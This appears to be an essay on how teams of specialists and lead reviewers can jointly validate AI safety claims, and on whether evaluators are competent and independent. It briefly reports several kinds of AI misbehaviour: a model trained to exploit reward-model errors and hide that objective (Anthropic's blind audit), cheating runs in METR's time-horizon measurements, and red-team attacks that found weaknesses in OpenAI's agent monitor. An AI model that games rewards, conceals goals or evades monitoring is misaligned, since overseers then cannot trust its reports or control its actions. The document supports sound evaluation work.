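Even when experts in every relevant field accept their part of an evaluation, someone has to put the parts together. A claim that a model gives beginners no material help with a biological agent may depend on the work of a virologist, a model evaluator, a security specialist and a statistician. None of them can check everything the others did. If each signs only for what they understand, it's unclear whether anyone has grounds to sign for the whole claim.

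### Knowledge that no one person holds

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that much of what people know rests on trust in experts whose evidence they haven't seen and might not understand. Suppose a virologist has evidence that a written test predicts how beginners perform in a laboratory, and a statistician on the same team has none. The statistician can still have good reasons to think the virologist did the necessary work, and Hardwig holds that this makes it rational for the statistician to believe the test predicts performance.

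The statistician's reasons for trusting the virologist are about the virologist and don't strengthen the case for the test, so a chain of trust has to end with someone who has evidence about the test itself. If nine members of a review team endorse a biology test only because they trust the tenth, the test has the support of one expert.

Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors about short-lived particles. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. The physicists then split into five groups, looked through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors did not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimental physicists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it.

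He reduces this kind of work to a chain of five people. A knows one fact and B knows another. C trusts A and can see what follows from A's fact. D trusts B and C and can see that their findings together imply the conclusion. E simply trusts D. Either D and E know the conclusion at second hand, or only the group knows it, in which case D can say "we know" but not "I know". In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) starts from the same cases and proposes a way for trust to ground knowledge, which would favour the first option.

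In this chain, C and D take the facts on trust but work out the implications themselves. A safety claim needs people who can do the same. A virologist may confirm that the tasks cover the steps where beginners fail, and a model evaluator may confirm that the testers drew out the model's full capability. Someone still has to know that a low score under those conditions means a beginner would fail in practice, and that knowledge may not belong to any existing specialty.

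The physicists also had some protection against error. A few of them wrote a draft, and the team then met to argue about the analysis. A review team could do the same. But one of the physicists also expected another group to produce considerably better results within three years, so a mistake would probably have been found. Reviewers of an AI safety claim may not have this later check, because a developer may release a model as soon as they approve the claim, and nobody else may ever see the same evidence.

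### Four ways to answer for the whole

Under the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States, engineers may not sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence, or documents that others prepared without their direction and control. When no single engineer fully understands a large project, the code still lets one engineer coordinate the work and seal the documents for the whole project (a seal is a licensed engineer's stamp), provided that only the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment sign and seal it.

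In a safety report that follows this pattern, a virologist would sign the judgment about the tasks, a statistician would sign the inference, and a coordinator would sign the whole, so readers could see whose competence each part depends on. The report is weakest where two parts meet. Suppose a structural engineer designs a floor for a ten-tonne machine, and a mechanical engineer later chooses one that weighs 14 tonnes. Each engineer's work may be correct on its own, so the coordinator has to notice the conflict. A conflict would be harder to notice if a virologist and a tester both wrote "beginner" but meant different kinds of people.

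In financial auditing, the auditor is responsible for the whole opinion, even when other specialists contribute to the work. An auditor of an oil company, for example, may need a geologist to estimate its oil reserves. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) covers such help in its standard ISA 620. IAASB (2026) defines an auditor's expert as a person or organisation with expertise outside accounting and auditing whose work helps the auditor obtain enough suitable evidence. Under the Hong Kong version of the standard, published by the city's accountancy institute, HKICPA, the auditor has "sole responsibility" for the opinion, and using an expert does not reduce it.

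The auditor therefore has good reason to choose experts carefully. IAASB (2025) describes new ethics rules to help accountants evaluate whether an outside expert has the competence, capabilities and objectivity the work requires. According to RSM's *IAASB issues new amendments on using the work of external experts*, the board amended ISA 620 to match in January 2026. A geologist who helped the oil company prepare its accounts falls under a different standard. Validators could borrow this distinction. A biologist who helped a developer write a test is in the position of the company's geologist, so a validator should get an expert opinion on that test from someone else.

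Sole responsibility suits financial audits because the final opinion is about accounts, which auditors understand. When a geologist supplies one figure, the auditor still understands the rest of the statement. A claim about biological weapons draws on several fields, so anyone who takes sole responsibility for it will be responsible for a lot of work they can't judge. They would still have a reason to look for gaps, since they could be blamed for them, but they would lack the knowledge to recognise them.

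In the 1980s, two large studies used expert judgment to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. Two federal agencies and an electricity industry institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which developed a process now used in several countries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* explains how the process works.

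A SSHAC study tries to represent the whole range of technically defensible views. An integration team collects the relevant data, models and methods. In the more thorough studies, scientists who favour rival models defend them at a workshop. The team, which is responsible for the technical judgments, then builds its own model, weighting each view it finds defensible, so that the result has a best estimate, a spread around it and outer limits. A separate review panel follows the work throughout, then writes to the sponsor to confirm that the team considered the relevant evidence, avoided bias and explained its decisions.

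The weights can matter a great deal. Suppose three models estimate the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the team weights them at 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The weighted average is about 1 in 735, more than 13 times the figure the team thinks most likely. Nearly three-quarters of that average comes from the model with the smallest weight, which a majority vote would have thrown out. This is also why NRC tells teams to exclude views they consider indefensible, instead of giving them a low weight to look inclusive.

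This approach would suit METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ in how they count the cheating runs. Reviewers could judge how defensible each method is and publish a weighted range.

Such a range may still be too narrow. NRC warns that experts tend to underestimate their uncertainty, fix on a particular number, leave assumptions unstated, or favour a model because they know its creator. It suggests telling experts about these habits and having the team's leader ask for the reasons and assumptions behind each judgment. A lead reviewer could do this without being an expert in every field. But a full study takes several workshops, and a developer may want to release a model within weeks. Reviewers could reserve the full process for questions that remain relevant from one model to the next, such as how well scores on written biology tests predict laboratory performance.

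For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose an arrangement closer to financial auditing. A lead auditor would hire specialist organisations where it lacks expertise, coordinate them, and take responsibility for the scope, assessments, conclusions and report. If a different firm checks the developer's information security, the lead auditor should see its findings. Otherwise that firm might look only for ordinary risks, such as theft of company secrets, while the AI specialists assume it has also checked whether someone could tamper with the training data.

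A lead auditor could also be a front for a subcontractor that does all the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors might have to sign their findings, which they say has improved results in financial auditing. Secrecy is a harder problem. To protect sensitive information, a developer may show some material to only part of the audit team, or have different auditors assess different parts of its operations. The lead auditor might then have to answer for evidence they had never seen.

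Combining these arrangements would probably work better than using any one of them. Specialists could sign for the parts they checked, as engineers do, and a lead reviewer could sign for the steps that connect those parts. Where specialists disagree about something the claim depends on, the report could give the range of defensible answers. The lead reviewer would then be responsible for less than a financial auditor is, but would have been able to check the work they answered for.

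### Mixed teams

Any of these arrangements needs the right specialists. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that a development role with no counterpart on the audit team "can't be audited". He also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. Matching roles matters more when auditors rely on talking to people, because someone who has built harnesses will know what to ask the engineer who built the developer's, and will notice an evasive answer.

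But an audit team with the same roles as the development team will have the same gaps. If a developer designed a test of honesty without a psychologist, the matching audit team won't have one either. A lead reviewer could avoid this by choosing specialists based on the facts the claim depends on, as in *Nieves*, and then checking the team against the list of development roles for missing expertise.

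In 2024, a working group of outside assessors for HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' information security, wrote guidelines for teams that assess the cybersecurity of AI systems. The team as a whole should have the expertise listed in the guidelines, including knowledge of AI models and how developers build them, cybersecurity, risk management and the relevant laws, but no single assessor needs all of it. Assessors who have never worked on AI can put a letter on file explaining how they made up for that lack of experience, for example through training before the job.

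The rule is realistic, because few people have all these skills. But a team can have a skill without using it where it is needed. If the only statistician spends the week reading security logs, the team satisfies the rule even though nobody has checked whether the sample was large enough. The lead reviewer should record who checked each link, and who checked that links that depend on each other fit together. Six links form 15 pairs, but many will need little attention.

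### How doubts add up

Specialists can each be confident in their own part and still leave a lot of doubt about the whole. Suppose each of the six links between a study and a safety claim has a 0.95 probability of being sound. If faults in different links are independent, the probability that all six are sound is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so six reassuring reports would still leave roughly a one in four chance that at least one link is unsound.

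If reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each of an argument's six links, the probability that the whole argument is sound depends on how faults in the links are related. It is highest, at 0.95, if a single mistake would break all six links and nothing else could break any of them. It is lowest, at 0.70, if no two links ever fail together, because the six 0.05 chances of failure then add up to 0.30. To be at least 95 per cent sure of the whole argument however the faults are related, reviewers would need to be about 99.2 per cent sure of each link, which a specialist who considers 95 per cent a high standard may not realise.

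Suppose the claim also depends on a seventh link that nobody is assigned to check, such as whether the developer tested the same version of the model that it plans to release. If this link has only a 0.7 probability of being sound, the probability that every link is sound, assuming independent faults, falls from 0.74 to 0.51. Making the six original links perfect would raise it to 0.70, but checking the seventh until it was as reliable as the others would raise it by almost exactly the same amount, probably with much less work.

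Anthropic and its contractor Irregular had a gap of this kind when each apparently relied on the other to keep a hacking test off the internet. A whole system of reviews can have one too. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed third-party assessment could overlook the most consequential ways AI causes harm. Adding specialists for the links already on the list would not help close such a gap.

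These probabilities are illustrative, because nobody can measure the soundness of a link so precisely. They also describe how sound the argument is, so the model could be much more likely to be safe than the figure of 0.51 suggests.

### When a majority vote goes wrong

If a team settles a disagreement by voting, it can approve every part of an argument and still reject the conclusion. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem in 2002. Suppose three reviewers agree that a low score is reassuring only if the tasks measure the dangerous ability and the testers drew out everything the model could do.

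| Reviewer | Do the tasks measure the ability? | Did the testers draw out the model's full ability? | Is the low score reassuring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the team approves the claim if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results, and rejects it two to one if it votes directly on the conclusion. More links can make the conflict worse. If six reviewers each doubt a different one of the six links, every link passes five to one, although no reviewer accepts the claim.

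The count also doesn't show who has the doubts. If C is a biologist and B is a model evaluator, each has found a fault in their own field, and two people from outside that field have outvoted them. If B is the biologist and C is the evaluator, each approves the part they know best and doubts only the other's. The votes are the same in both cases, but the claim is much weaker when specialists doubt the parts in their own fields.

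List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it counts every member equally, treats every question alike and decides each question only from members' answers to it. A team can avoid this problem by giving up one of these conditions. For example, it could let the relevant specialist decide each premise and then derive the conclusion from those decisions.

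But an outsider's good objection wouldn't count under that rule. Hardwig argues that people outside a field can raise objections but should let the experts judge whether those objections are sound. So on a review team, the biologist should have to answer the evaluator's doubts about the tasks, even if the evaluator has no vote on them. The lead reviewer should also ask all the members whether they accept the overall claim. If most don't, the lead reviewer should withhold approval until the team finds out why, because approving a dangerous model is usually worse than delaying a safe one.

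### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people, according to Fox Business' *FAA approved Boeing's 737 Max but failed to properly review it*. In both, pilots fought MCAS, a flight-control function that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down and had activated by accident. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft in 2017, asked an international team to review how it had approved the flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, led the team's 28 members, who came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

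Engineers at Boeing and the FAA had examined many parts of the 737 MAX. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a "complete and integrated function". The documents were so extensive and fragmented that the reviewers had trouble judging whether Boeing had fully shown that it met the requirements.

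Boeing also changed MCAS during the work, extending software designed for high-speed turns to low speeds as well. Hart described how a relatively benign system became a much more aggressive one. Nobody consistently updated the safety assessments to match. A specialist's sound judgment about an early version of MCAS might therefore not have applied to the aircraft Boeing sold.

Some of the problems arose because different groups each lacked some of the relevant knowledge. Boeing's hazard assessment assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve strong forces on the controls, but the crews in the two accidents did not respond that way. Experts in human behaviour might have questioned this assumption, but the FAA had very few of them on its certification staff. The FAA board that assesses pilots' training needs was also not fully aware of MCAS, because the description of it had been removed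 from the draft manual for flight crews.

These gaps occurred even though the FAA followed its rule for updated aircraft. The rule requires a manufacturer to reassess the parts it has changed and the parts those changes affect, but not all the ways they interact across the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the rule worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their combined effects. It recommended assessing how every change affects the whole aircraft, including the people who fly and maintain it. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it reused earlier findings for a new model and tested only the features it had changed.

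Dividing the work was only part of the problem. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing for approvals, some FAA engineers had limited experience of key technical matters, and the reviewers heard reports of undue pressure on Boeing staff who did certification work. A whole-aircraft assessment might not have overcome all this. Still, the certification process had a good record. Hart credited it with a major role in producing airliners that, worldwide, had averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Certification in parts can evidently work well for a long time and still miss a dangerous interaction, and AI reviewers have no comparable record.

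The international team was also asked to consider whether the design was suitable for maintenance, but it lacked maintenance experts and reported that it couldn't judge. AI reviewers should be equally willing to leave a link unapproved when nobody on the team can check it.

Boeing later did some of the missing work. After meeting with a technical advisory board in September 2019, it wrote a document explaining how its hazard assessments for the whole aircraft and for separate systems fitted together. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that the board accepted this analysis, and later an integrated safety assessment dated August 2020, almost two years after the first crash.

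### Testing whether joint certification works

The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can show whether the team behind a SSHAC earthquake study represented the right range of views, and adds that if such a test existed, nobody would need the process. Confidence in the study has to come from how faithfully the team followed the process and from the panel's endorsement. A team of AI reviewers could be tested more directly, using the same planted faults that could test a single validator.

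Researchers could test whether a lead reviewer helps a team of specialists by planting faults in safety evaluations, randomly assigning a lead reviewer to some teams, and comparing how many faults each group finds. The most useful faults would be inconsistencies between documents that different specialists check, because each document would look fine on its own. For example, the threat scenario might define a beginner as someone with no scientific training, while the recruitment records show that several volunteers had biology degrees. Researchers would also need to include sound evaluations, since a team that objected to everything would find every planted fault.

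Even a perfect result is convincing only over many cases, as with tests in which a model never misbehaves. A team must find 59 planted faults in a row to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that it misses fewer than 5 per cent. Researchers can plant only the faults they think of, and an unassigned link is dangerous largely because nobody has thought of it.

Two complete teams assessing the same claim separately would help with this. Comparing the two earthquake studies of the 1980s revealed a problem that neither could have shown alone. If two AI review teams disagreed about the same evidence, the developer could not fairly present either answer as settled. Agreement would be encouraging, but less so if both teams used the same tools or relied on the same expert for a crucial step.

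Teams could also make predictions that can soon be checked, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within three months of release. If outcomes that a team rates 90 per cent likely happen only 60 per cent of the time, regulators should trust its broader conclusions less. A useful record would need many predictions, probably over several releases, and even a good record would be limited evidence of how well the team judges rare disasters.

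## How to tell whether a validator is competent and independent

A record of predictions takes several releases to build, and somebody has to choose the validators long before that. The people who know a model best usually work for its developer, used to work there, or hope the developer will invite them back. The legislators and company directors who appoint validators often know too little about testing to compare the candidates. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI pointed out at an October 2024 workshop that outside evaluation was growing without a clear framework for deciding which evaluators were trustworthy, and in what areas.

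### What a layperson can go by

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) describes five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's, the agreement of other experts, assessments by people qualified to judge expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' past records.

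A novice usually can't check the premises of an expert's argument, but can notice whether one side answers the other's objections. Goldman counted this as indirect evidence of expertise. For example, a reader who knows no biology can see that OpenAI did not share the biology thresholds METR asked about in the gpt-oss review. But quick answers to every objection may only show that an expert is practised at debate.

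Arguments are even less useful when the evidence is secret. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, distinguishes reports that state the facts behind their conclusions from reports that amount to "based on private facts, things look ok". He doesn't think the second kind is always wrong, because it lets an auditor use information the company would never publish. But readers of such a report can assess only the auditor.

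A credential is only as reliable as the exam behind it, and experts' interests can be hard to compare when both have something at stake. Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence. Few people can follow an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Similarly, outsiders could see in 2026 that the claim that a hacking test was sealed off from the internet had been wrong at several organisations, even if they didn't understand how the test worked.

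Unless all validators have to disclose their mistakes, judging them by their past records favors those that stay silent. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Someone comparing METR with a rival that has disclosed no incidents can't tell whether the rival has better security or just hasn't reported its incidents.

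### Doing the work and discussing it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise that are easy to confuse in an interview. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field well enough to add to it. People with interactional expertise can discuss that work competently with those who do it, usually after spending a long time with them.

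Collins had spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In an experiment that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and one of these physicists each answered seven questions about the field, and nine other researchers compared the answers. Seven of the researchers couldn't tell which answers were the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

A validator who approves elicitation needs contributory expertise, because the mistakes are in details that only someone who has built a harness would think to check. A lead reviewer can't have that expertise in every field a claim depends on, but could learn to discuss each field well enough to notice when a specialist's answer doesn't fit the question. A regulator's staff could aim for the same level.

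Selecting validators by formal qualifications can also miss people who can do the work. Collins and Evans discuss the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from Chernobyl reached their land in 1986. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed on the hills, which mattered for the government's restrictions, but official scientists took little notice of them. A search for validators with doctorates would likewise overlook a laboratory technician who has trained dozens of beginners and may know more than a professor about where novices fail.

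Collins's success suggests that interviews are a risky way to choose validators. If specialists couldn't identify their own colleague from written answers, a legislator has little chance of telling someone who tests models from someone who has only read a lot about testing them. Whoever makes the appointment would learn more by giving the candidates some work to do.

### Tests with known answers

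In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke described a method he had developed for testing experts who estimate uncertain quantities. Each expert gives three figures for every quantity. They think the true value has a 5 per cent chance of falling below the first, a 50 per cent chance of falling below the second and a 95 per cent chance of falling below the third. The organiser mixes in "seed" questions whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't.

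An expert's calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed, if the expert's percentages were accurate. An information score is higher for narrower ranges. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and can exclude anyone whose calibration score falls below a chosen level. The weights determine how much each expert's estimates count on questions whose answers are not yet known.

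Suppose there are 20 seed questions. For a well-calibrated expert, about one true value should fall below the lowest figure, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest. An overconfident expert might have five in each group, so ranges meant to contain 90 per cent of the answers contain only half. This expert's calibration score would be about 0.0001, and the expert would have almost no influence on the result, however narrow the ranges were.

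The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could have supplied a seed question, because experts estimated beforehand how many novices would succeed with AI, and their estimate was far too high. Other seed questions could be how far a score will rise with ten times as much compute, or what share of runs a second team will judge to be cheating.

Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that the method's advantage over simply averaging the experts' answers might disappear on questions other than the seed questions used to set the weights. Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this on 33 later studies in 2017, and the weighted answers did better in most of them. The seed questions still have to resemble the real one, because someone who predicts benchmark scores accurately may be poor at predicting what attackers will do.

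Validators also have to judge documents and data, and planted faults test that ability more directly. The organiser must count false alarms as well as misses. Suppose validator A objects to nine of ten faulty evaluations but also to eight of ten sound ones, while validator B objects to seven of the faulty ones and one of the sound ones. A finds more faults, but if one real evaluation in five is faulty, A's objections are right only about 22 per cent of the time, and B's about 64 per cent. B's approvals are also slightly more reliable, since about 8 per cent of the evaluations B approves are faulty, compared with 11 per cent for A.

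### Anthropic's blind audit

In March 2025, Anthropic published an exercise in which researchers planted the fault in the model itself. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes how they trained a model to exploit errors in its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. They invented a list of these errors, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and put documents describing them in the training data. They also trained the model to conceal its objective.

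Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them had the model's weights (its internal numbers) and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They questioned the model, searched the data, and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can often recognise as concepts. The fourth team could only send the model requests and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

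Auditors probably need deep access, but this exercise is weak evidence for it. It involved only one model, and only the fourth team had restricted access, so that team might have failed for other reasons. The planted objective had also left written traces in the training data, which might not exist for a model that developed a hidden aim by accident.

Candidate validators should take a test with the same access they will have in the real job, because a team that can find a hidden objective with the model's weights may be unable to do so through a chat window. If candidates fail, the organiser can repeat the test with more access to find out whether skill or access was the problem.

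### When reviewers agree

Goldman warned that extra experts add little if they merely repeat what others believe. Statisticians can estimate roughly how much they add. Suppose *n* reviewers each estimate how often a safeguard fails, their estimates are equally accurate, and the errors of every pair of reviewers have the same correlation, *r*. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones.

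Five reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent reviewers (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)). At the same correlation, a hundred reviewers would be equivalent to just under two, and no number could be equivalent to more than two. But a pair whose errors correlate at only 0.1 would be equivalent to about 1.8, slightly more than the five. A developer that names five reviewers trained in the same methods may therefore have weaker support than one that names a model evaluator and a virologist.

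Planted faults can be used to estimate how correlated two reviewers' errors are. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 faults out of 100. If they erred independently, they would have about nine misses in common. If they have 20 in common, the correlation is about 0.5. Without such a test, an outsider can look for common causes of error, such as shared tools, teachers and funders, or reliance on the same earlier report, as with the DNA rulings in *Williams*.

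### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A competent validator can still report what the client wants. The best evidence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment. Under the ordinary system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

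For two years, the researchers and the state regulator randomly assigned auditors to about half of the 473 plants in the study and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians remeasured pollution at a random sample of plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false reading.

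Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so better training or a harder exam would not have solved the problem. Because the changes were introduced together, we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most. The experiment also relied on a second measurement that everyone could accept as true, which AI evaluations often lack. A regulator could still have another team rescore a random sample of transcripts, or insert faulty evaluations into a validator's ordinary work without warning.

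Several organisations that test AI models limit the money they take from AI companies. METR has said that it takes no payment from them for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. It relies on donors, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Apollo Research charges companies a market rate that never depends on the result, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*. It refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff off work involving any company in which they have a financial interest.

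METR's policy does more to remove the incentive that distorted the audits in Gujarat, but donors can have their own views about AI, and evaluators still need a developer's permission to work on its unreleased models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being cautious because they hope the companies will invite them back. Even an evaluator that refuses all payment can feel this pressure. Shlegeris says Redwood feels it less than others because it does not depend much on official relationships with developers.

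Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank in Washington, compares the present system with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for a good rating. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. A common fund would copy one part of the Gujarat reform. Random assignment would be harder to copy because so few teams can do some of this work, but a regulator could at least choose among the qualified teams.

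### Putting evaluators inside the company

The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei and Altman promised to let evaluators in. The signatories set out five conditions. Evaluators should be independent, which means that they keep editorial control and that no AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them or pays them according to their findings. Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies should be allowed to redact only narrow categories of information, and only for a limited time.

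The fourth condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, when evaluators reach unflattering conclusions. The fifth is the same access that the company's own senior risk staff have, including private conversations with employees. The signatories present embedding as a supplement to wider public scrutiny. Some of them work at Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which stood to gain from the requested access. That is a reason to read the fifth condition with some care, but the other four mostly restrict what a company and its evaluators can arrange between themselves.

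Critics think that having auditors work inside the company is itself a problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors who have a company badge and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects commercial and political considerations to decide what a company redacts, even though Amodei promised that Anthropic would not remove a finding for being unfavourable.

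But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, and embedding auditors in a company is the easiest way to provide it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Close access has also led to criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses.

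Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors work for a public authority, and the bank can't remove them. American regulators also move lead examiners between banks every few years, partly to stop them from growing too close to a bank's staff.

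AI companies could adopt fixed terms too. They could also separate producing facts, for example by attacking a monitoring system, from analysing what all the evidence implies. Shlegeris thinks people too often combine these two jobs, and he doubts that one organisation needs to do both. People inside the company could gather the facts, while others who had never met its staff judged whether the safety claim followed. The second group would be less likely to go easy on friends, but it would depend on the first to notice what was missing.

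### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) covers both OpenAI's stated reasons for firing three employees and their responses. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had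 once needed access to the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards. All three believed the stated reasons were pretexts.

OpenAI said the three AI safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo the company shared with reporters, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company also cited a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). METR declined to comment.

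The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI has not published details of the violations, and it may have legal reasons not to. The three know only what the company told them, and they have an interest in how others see their dismissal. Goldman's novice would have very little argument to examine, and both parties have strong interests.

The three warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals. The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them. In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three asked the company to keep its promise to embed evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and support open discussion with outside researchers. They also wanted it to state clearly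 how staff may work with outside groups.

OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that it would have to show its support by giving something up. Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but so far it has not, and in November it named METR as one of its four assessors.

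### What the companies have agreed to

Before the companies announced any terms, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia. Anthropic then became more flexible. Its agreement with METR comes closest to the Forum's conditions, and the other agreements vary widely.

| Assessor | Access | Publication | Source |
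|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access roughly like that of the company's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Channel NewsAsia |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve it | Channel NewsAsia |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential material to come out, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Mowshowitz |
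| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Editorial control, subject to redactions; nothing on models used only inside OpenAI | Transluce |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public | Mowshowitz |

METR's work at OpenAI will begin with the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. But Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, points out that OpenAI described the scope as narrower than METR had proposed.

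The companies differ most over conversations with staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only to employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Von Arx told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

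The rule on models used only inside OpenAI seriously limits Transluce's public report. One such model ran most of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed dangerous behaviour in a similar model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it couldn't publish the result.

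Some of the assessors have other ties to the companies. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic's evaluators must not hold its shares or receive funding from it. METR seems to meet that standard. Faculty may find it harder to show this independence, because Anthropic and Faculty's parent company, Accenture, are both investing in their joint evaluation work. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that an AI developer has considered buying is in a different position from a non-profit.

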